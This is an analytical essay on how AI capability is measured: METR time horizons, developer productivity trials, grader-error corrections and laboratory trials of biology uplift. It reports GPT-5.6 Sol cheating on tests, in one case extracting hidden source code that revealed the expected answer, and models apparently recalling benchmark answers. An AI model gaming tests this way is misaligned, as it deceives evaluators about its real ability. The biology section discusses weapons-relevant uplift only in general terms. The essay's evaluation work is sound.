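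The author trusts the growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because an error that makes every horizon three times too long doesn't affect the doubling time. This defence is good, but it works only if the error stays constant. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest, so a systematic error in the long tasks could distort the recent trend.

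METR's suite can no longer measure the best models well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, listing a horizon of at least 16 hours and noting that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. As of early September 2026, METR had added no newer model to the page.

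METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (with an interval of 5 to 40). Discarding those runs gave 71 hours (with an interval of 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

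METR has since tried a measure based on money, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Unlike the time horizon, this measure has no pass mark and doesn't run out of harder tasks as quickly, but it has been tried on only one contest so far.

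### METR's trials with working developers

Experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, even though agents' ability to complete hour-long software tasks suggests that programmers who use them should work faster. Sixteen open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer.

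This result is compatible with the time horizon because the two measure different things. The time horizon concerns an agent working alone on an unfamiliar, self-contained task, while the trial concerned people who knew their projects well. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes for a job and an agent has a 50% chance of doing it. If she spends 30 minutes writing instructions, waiting and checking, and does the job by hand whenever the agent fails, she needs 60 minutes on average (30 + 0.5 × 60), so the agent saves her no time despite its one-hour horizon. At a 40% success rate, she would take 10% longer than without the agent. The trial was evidence against the claim that benchmark success means faster programmers, at least for the tools and programmers it studied.

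In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger and that its estimate is a bad proxy for it.

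The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose AI cuts working time by 5% on six of ten tasks and by 50% on the other four, and all ten take equally long by hand. The true saving across all ten is 23%. If developers submit only the first six, even a perfectly run randomized trial will find a saving of 5%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks in the trial.

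METR also found that some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they couldn't say how long either had taken. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that everyone must do, and a design in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. The last design would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would make recruitment harder, since developers who dislike giving up AI for half their work will also dislike giving it up entirely.

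Even in a trial without these faults, researchers would have to define "faster". In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. For example, a programmer might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour when it would have taken her ten hours without AI. That is a tenfold speedup, but she would never have started the task without AI, and the dashboard may be worth very little to her employer.

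### Records of real work

Companies' own records avoid the problem of volunteers who refuse to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured by merged *pull requests* (proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting them). The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

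AI's share of this increase is less certain. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who hadn't yet started, gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They may be right, but the evidence that AI increased output is still much stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

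Once managers make a number a target, staff can raise it without doing more work. He et al. checked for this and found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also rose faster than routine maintenance. The researchers acknowledge that none of this measures how much the added code accomplished.

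The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality did not fall. Over the same period, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. A steady acceptance rate is weak evidence of steady quality when reviewers are looking less closely. Reversals are better evidence because they happen after acceptance, but they miss faults that nobody has noticed yet. Survey respondents in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also reported that AI-written code adds to reviewers' work and can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Surveys and company logs are prone to different errors, so their agreement makes the decline in review somewhat more credible.

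AI use was also associated with a 44% increase in output in repositories created since 2022, but only a 12% increase, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in older ones. This difference might help explain why the experienced developers in METR's first trial slowed down. But METR's second trial weakly suggests the opposite pattern, because the new recruits, whose projects included smaller and less mature ones, gained less than the returning developers.

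Data from inside AI companies are the closest real-world counterpart to the time horizon. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often agents succeed at tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Putting a curve like METR's through these figures, with each group's tasks at the geometric middle of its range, gives a rough time horizon for real research work:

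| Chance of success | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the growth rate on METR's benchmark. Its level in October, however, was far below the 16 hours or more that METR had measured for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. The 80% horizon hardly grew. Most of these values lie outside the range of the data, the 80% ones far outside it, so they are only indicative. One possible reason for the slow growth of the 80% horizon is that agents remain poor at some kinds of work, however short the task. In OpenAI's breakdown, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

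Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He puts the real horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and at nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from merged benchmark scores were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap comes from how horizons are defined, because METR times outsiders who don't know the project. Naam notes that insiders may be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a factor of three or four. He also concludes that real capabilities are growing much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. The OpenAI figures support this conclusion at 80% success but not at 50%.

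OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. In an earlier report from September with the same main title, OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded and that the published rates left out uncertain cases. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also warned in November that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). METR's volunteers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, whereas OpenAI's researchers may delegate mainly those tasks. If so, METR's trial understates how much AI helps programmers, and OpenAI's success rates overstate the share of its research that agents could do.

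## Checking automatic graders against human judgement

An AI classifier decided which of the tasks at OpenAI counted as successes, so its mistakes carried over into the published success rates. Many figures about AI systems have this problem because hardly anyone can pay people to read 100,000 transcripts. But people can read a few hundred and compare their verdicts with the grader's.

### METR's study with software maintainers

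SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent sees a real report of a bug or missing feature and has to write a code change that resolves it. The grader is a set of automatic tests that the agent can't see. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass if the change solves the problem, and the rest check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

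In March 2026, METR compared these tests with the judgement of four active maintainers of the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written code changes covering 95 of the 500 problems. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Anthropic models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, as they normally would, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

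In their main analysis, the researchers assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. To check this assumption, they also showed the maintainers 31 failed changes covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid solution to only one of those problems.

A maintainer may reject a good change, since reviewers differ in taste and can be inconsistent. METR therefore included as controls 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these controls. They rated about 85% of them as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over minor problems.

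The researchers then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%, meaning that its work was accepted half as often as human work that had already proved good enough. The test scores needed no adjustment, because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

After this adjustment, the test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Some rejections were about style, but maintainers also found changes that broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

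METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate, which has a 95% range of about 54% to 80% because it comes from only 47 controls. The two published gaps imply that, before adjustment, the models averaged about 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers. Dividing 23% by each end of the range and subtracting the result from 58% gives a gap of about 16 to 29 points. The gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted about 39% of good work, which is well below the range, so it is very likely real, though its size is uncertain.

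The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. The gap itself appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

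The choice of grader also changes the time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's problems don't vary much in length.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer revises a change after review. Better prompting might have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, on old problems whose human solutions they might have recognised. Recognition would have made the controls look too good and the gap too large, but the maintainers also ignored missing tests in the AI's changes, which worked in the AI's favour. The study covers models only up to 2025. Its lasting finding is that passing these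 tests is a lower standard than satisfying the people who have to maintain the code, which makes the slowdown in METR's first developer trial a little less surprising.

### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems from the same benchmark that the company's model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one test imports a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't ask for. One such problem describes a single bug, but its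 tests cover three.

This is compatible with METR's single faulty rejection in 27 problems. One in 27 is consistent with an underlying rate of up to about 19%, and OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are likely to turn up. The 82 faulty problems OpenAI found are about 16% of the whole benchmark, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

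If models can rarely solve those 82 problems legitimately, the highest legitimate score is around 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Some models had probably seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required, which it associated with a later version of the software. Every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce some original fixes or details of the problem texts. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

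It has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed.

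Models' scores on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests explain some of these passes, since OpenAI's reviewers found tasks where an incomplete fix was enough to pass. A score can therefore be too high on some tasks and too low on others, and nobody can correct it without knowing how often each error occurs.

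### Correcting a rate for grader error

Where testers do know both error rates, the correction is simple algebra. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. A grader's flags include the true cases it catches and the non-cases it flags by mistake:

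observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

METR's division by 68% is a special case in which the maintainers are taken to accept 68% of good changes (68% sensitivity) and no bad ones (100% specificity). If they did accept some bad changes, the models' true rate was lower and the gap was wider.

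Suppose a grader flags 35 in every 100,000 conversations for some rare misbehaviour, with a specificity of 99.98% and a sensitivity of 90%. The true rate is (0.00035 + 0.9998 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9998 − 1), or about 17 per 100,000, so the flagged rate is about double the true rate despite the grader's high specificity. About 20 of the 35 flags are false, and the other 15 are 90% of the real cases.

The result hardly depends on sensitivity. At 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 19 per 100,000. Specificity is another matter:

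| Specificity | False flags per 100,000 | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 10 | 28 |
| 99.98% | 20 | 17 |
| 99.97% | 30 | 6 |
| 99.96% | 40 | below zero |

To measure specificity, people have to confirm that a set of conversations contains no misbehaviour and then count how many of them the grader flags. With 10,000 such negatives they should expect two false flags, and a count of two is compatible with anything from 2 to 72 false flags per 100,000. That is useless here. With 100,000 negatives and 20 false flags, the range is 12 to 31, which puts the true rate between about 5 and 25. To know the false-flag rate to within 5 per 100,000, the testers need

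negatives = 1.96² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / margin² = 3.84 × 0.0002 / 0.00005²

or about 307,000. At two minutes each, that is more than five years' work for one person. Even then, the 35 flags are themselves a sample. If they came from just 100,000 conversations, chance alone would leave the true rate anywhere from about 5 to 32.

Having people read the flagged conversations takes much less work. Reading all 35 would show which 15 flags are real, so the testers would no longer need to know the grader's specificity. They would still have to estimate how many cases the grader misses, for example by planting 100 known cases. If the grader caught 90 of them, the estimated rate would rise from 15 to between 16 and 18 per 100,000, before allowing for chance in the count itself. Planted cases may be easier to spot than natural ones, though, in which case the true rate is higher.

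Small checks are good enough for common behaviours. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of comments by reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With three errors in 94, the share of dissimilar pairs it wrongly labels as similar could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That is tolerable if a fifth of all pairs are similar, but if only one in a thousand is, most of the pairs it labels as similar will be wrong.

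### When the grader treats models differently

The correction assumes that a grader makes the same errors on the new material as on the checked material. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison of two models can be badly wrong when this assumption fails. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from a benchmark, and a third model, Mistral Large, graded them. By the benchmark's answer key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. The raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction, using the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49.

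The grader was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a coin toss, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Since the formula divides by this number, a small mismatch becomes a large error when the number is low. Fiedler recommends reporting the number separately for each model, and weakening the claim when the values differ or are low.

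Such differences arise partly because graders favour their own answers and those of related models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, every language model tested ranked its own answer higher than models outside its family did. The models also overrated answers from others in their family by about the same amount. Hiding which model had written an answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists when graders use detailed marking criteria, and that it is stronger on answers the grader recognises as its own.

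A grader that ranks a related model's answer highly isn't necessarily biased, because that answer may be the better one. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses this problem. Comparing how several graders rank the same answer, as in the medical study, largely deals with it, but the outside graders are also language models and might all be wrong.

They often are wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of *n* graders, they are worth about

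effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine graders with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. Some of the test sentences are ambiguous, so a few of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings, but Kohli found that question difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

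Newer models make fewer grading errors but have more of those errors in common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each model picked the better response 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three models together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have.

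Choosing graders from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of graders, model family hardly mattered, and the five best graders agreed with one another more than with people (0.46 against 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement). So a second AI grader is a poor independent measurement, and testers need human labels for each model they grade.

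### Prediction-powered inference

Human labels go further if testers combine them with the automatic grades. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for this, which for averages is close to a technique that survey statisticians already used. The grader scores a large sample. People label a small random sample from the same source, which the grader scores as well. The estimate is

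true rate ≈ grader's rate in the large sample − (grader's rate − human rate) in the small sample

The part in brackets is the grader's average error, so the method works without separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. The size of the grader's bias doesn't matter, provided the bias is the same in both samples and the human labels are right.

Suppose testers want to know how often a model flatters its users. An automatic grader flags 24% of 20,000 replies as flattery. People read a random 500 of those replies and find flattery in 100 (20%). The grader flagged 115 of the same 500 (23%), 90 of them correctly, and missed 10. Its rate on the sample is therefore 3 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 20,000 replies is 24% − 3% = 21%.

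The 95% interval, with *d* for the grader's verdict minus the human one on each reply (1, 0 or −1), is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of d / 500 + variance of the grader's verdicts / 20,000)

The grader and the humans disagree on 35 of the 500 replies, so the variance of *d* is 35 ÷ 500 − 0.03², or 0.069. The variance of the grader's verdicts is 0.24 × 0.76, or 0.18. The interval is 21% ± 2.4 points. The 500 human labels alone would have given 20% ± 3.5 points. The testers would have needed nearly 1,100 human labels to narrow that to ± 2.4 points.

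The method's gain over human labels alone comes from the grader's agreement with people on individual replies, and a bad enough grader makes the method worse than those labels. A refined version multiplies the grader's scores by a weight that approaches zero when the grader is useless, leaving just the human average. Rare behaviours remain difficult to measure. In the example with 35 flags per 100,000, false flags are more common than real cases. The unweighted method would need about 330,000 human labels to estimate the rate to within 5 per 100,000, compared with about 256,000 if people read conversations at random with no grader.

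Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction when both use the same random labels. But Lee and colleagues show that the older correction still works if the labelled sample has a different share of true cases from the large one, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. It therefore suits testers who have old labels or have deliberately collected rare cases. Testers who can label a fresh random sample from each model are better served by prediction-powered inference. In Fiedler's biology comparison, its refined version with fresh labels correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

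Current graders may save less labour than testers hope. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right more than 85% of the time before their correction can beat averaging the same number of human labels. None of the seven graders they tried on chatbot comparisons was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. A much weaker model was good enough on an easier benchmark. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human voters on 68% of such comparisons. That agreement would let weighted prediction-powered inference save only about 13% of the labels if the votes were evenly split.

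Kohli cites a proof that when a grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. (The saving in the flattery example was slightly more than half, so it would require a more capable grader.) A developer testing its most capable model usually has no better model to use as the grader, so it will need at least half as many human labels as it would without a grader.

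## Checking biology benchmarks with laboratory trials

Readers can tell whether a chatbot has answered a biology question correctly, but not whether the answer would help someone at a laboratory bench. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Luca Righetti, who helped run the largest laboratory trial so far, writes in a note for METR that it remained unclear whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Researchers call this help *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other resources, usually the internet alone.

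Developers took precautions without waiting for an answer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out dangerous uplift, according to the model's *System card* (2025). OpenAI and Google also added precautions that year, and benchmark results influenced such decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Several steps separate a good benchmark score from success in the laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions, so the model gets the relevant details in the right terms. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, carry out the advice by hand, and keep doing so through every stage of a long procedure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has evidence on one of these steps. The odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts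 with AI as for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9), but they would still have had to carry out the protocol.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested the links that don't require a laboratory. They gave novices problems from eight biology benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. With access to several models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with model access also did better than experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks where the two could be compared.

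The novices with AI often scored lower than the models would have alone. On the virology test where o3 had done so well, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI 28%, while the latest models score 55% to 61% without a human, according to the Hindustan Times. Some of that gap may be because the novices used older models. But they would probably have scored higher by pasting in each question and copying the answer than by trying to help.

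The size of the uplift is less certain than the interval suggests. Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, did the written benchmarks, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Most were hourly staff who got no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this pay arrangement as a reason to trust that participants didn't cheat. It also gave participants little reason to spend hours on a question they couldn't answer, which would make the internet-only scores too low. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* objects that only one of the benchmarks, a long virology task, was close enough to misuse to be very informative about weapons. On that task, every participant received the key published paper, which probably made AI's advantage look smaller than it was.

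The study measured success with questions like those in existing benchmarks, so it is good evidence that novices can get useful answers from a model, but no evidence about how well they could do laboratory work.

### Novices in a laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory first ran a small pilot, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure using harmless materials, and staff helped anyone who got stuck. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After second attempts, the paper reports four successes with ChatGPT and three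 without, although the successes it describes in the internet-only group add up to two.

The pilot's main lesson is Romero-Severson and colleagues' advice to choose a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because otherwise there is no room for AI to help.

The much larger trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, met that condition but had the opposite problem. Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were switched off. Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. Scientists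 who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the criteria.

Three of the trial's five tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) made up the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The researchers had registered this comparison in advance as the trial's main outcome.

### What nine completions can rule out

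The trial found no effect on completing the core sequence, but it was unlikely to detect a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If two more people with AI had finished and one fewer without, the success rates would have been 7.8% with AI and 5.3% without, and the trial might have been reported as evidence that AI helps novices.

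The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of finishing to about a quarter or more than doubled it. But four completions among 77 people are compatible only with an underlying rate of about 1% to 13%, which excludes the 40% in the researchers' plan. The chatbots of early 2025 therefore did not enable a typical novice to do this work in eight weeks.

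Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are similar, so results from tasks that many people completed help to estimate the effect on tasks that few completed. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that the success rate with AI is 1.42 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. The estimates suggest a modest benefit, but they are also consistent with no benefit or a doubling of the success rate.

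The strongest evidence that AI helped comes from partial progress on the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. A separate statistical model of how far participants got put the probability that AI helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. In cell culture, 69% of participants succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier.

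### Why AI didn't help more

A natural explanation is that laboratory work needs skills that nobody can learn from text. This is consistent with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Heavier AI users were also not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause when they and a colleague read the participants' chats and notebooks. The cloning task began with choosing materials, which needs only a computer. The trial counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. By their last attempt, only 29 of the 56 were using a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. The original count therefore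 made the hands-on work seem a bigger obstacle than it was.

The models had often given bad advice, especially in reply to poorly written prompts. Novices don't write prompts the way benchmark makers do, so the benchmarks were a poor guide even to a step done on a screen. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they think future trials could find more uplift.

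The 41% probably overstates how well the others would have done with better advice, since people who chose the right materials may also have been better with their hands. The reanalysis also has counts only for the AI group, so it can't by itself explain why the two groups did equally well. Still, it weakens the claim that inexperience will keep novices from succeeding. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on that barrier.

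### The trial as a proxy

The question is what a malicious person could do with AI, but the trial used harmless substitute tasks, paid volunteers and models from mid-2025. Some of these differences affect how many people finish the tasks, and others affect how much AI helps them.

Several features of the trial made the work easier than the real task. The substitute virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project. Half of the participants were studying biological subjects. All of this would make the trial's completion rates overestimate those of an ordinary novice working alone.

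Other conditions made the work harder. Participants had 156 hours, couldn't study the topics at home and couldn't ask anyone for help. A determined person could take a year and find a friend who knows the techniques. Volunteers on an hourly wage may also give up sooner than someone committed to a cause, although this trial did pay a bonus for completing it.

The main limitation of the uplift result is the age of the models. Results for mid-2025 models probably understate what later ones can do, and a trial of this length is out of date soon after it ends. Participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. More practised users might gain more. Supplying the laboratory removed some planning and organising that AI might have been good at, which would also make uplift look too small. Removing the safety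 classifiers would make uplift look larger, since members of the public would have met more refusals. This suits a worst-case test but makes the result a poor estimate of uplift from the products as sold.

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that the trial covered only a fraction of the work needed to build a weapon and that the odds fall with every added step. Seven steps with a 50% chance each leave less than a 1% chance of success. That is right if the steps are independent, but the trial's results suggest they aren't. The internet group's success rates on the three core tasks were 55%, 18% and 12%, which multiply to about 1%, yet 6.6% of the group completed all three. In the AI group, the product is 2%, but 5.2% completed all three. Part of the reason is that participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.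 The rest is probably that the same few capable people kept succeeding. Long chains of steps are still hard, but multiplying average success rates understates what can be done by the most capable novices, who are the ones to worry about.

The UK AI Security Institute reports more worrying results from its own unpublished studies, in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The institute doesn't report how a group without AI did, so these results don't measure uplift. Heavier users may have succeeded more often because they were keener and worked harder.

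### Novices or experts

Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. People with training can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers, so AI may help them more and bring them to a dangerous level of ability first. If so, a trial that shows novices succeeding would be a very late warning. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also suggests that people with university-level biology training may benefit more than novices.

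The objection is stronger because trained biologists are more likely than novices to succeed without AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI doubles everyone's chance of success, from 20% to 40% for trained biologists and from 0.1% to 0.2% for novices. AI then adds 20 successes for every 100 biologists who try and one for every 1,000 novices. Novices with bad intentions would have to outnumber biologists with bad intentions by 200 to one for AI to add as many successes among them. They might, since very few people are trained biologists, so the objection doesn't make trials with novices pointless.

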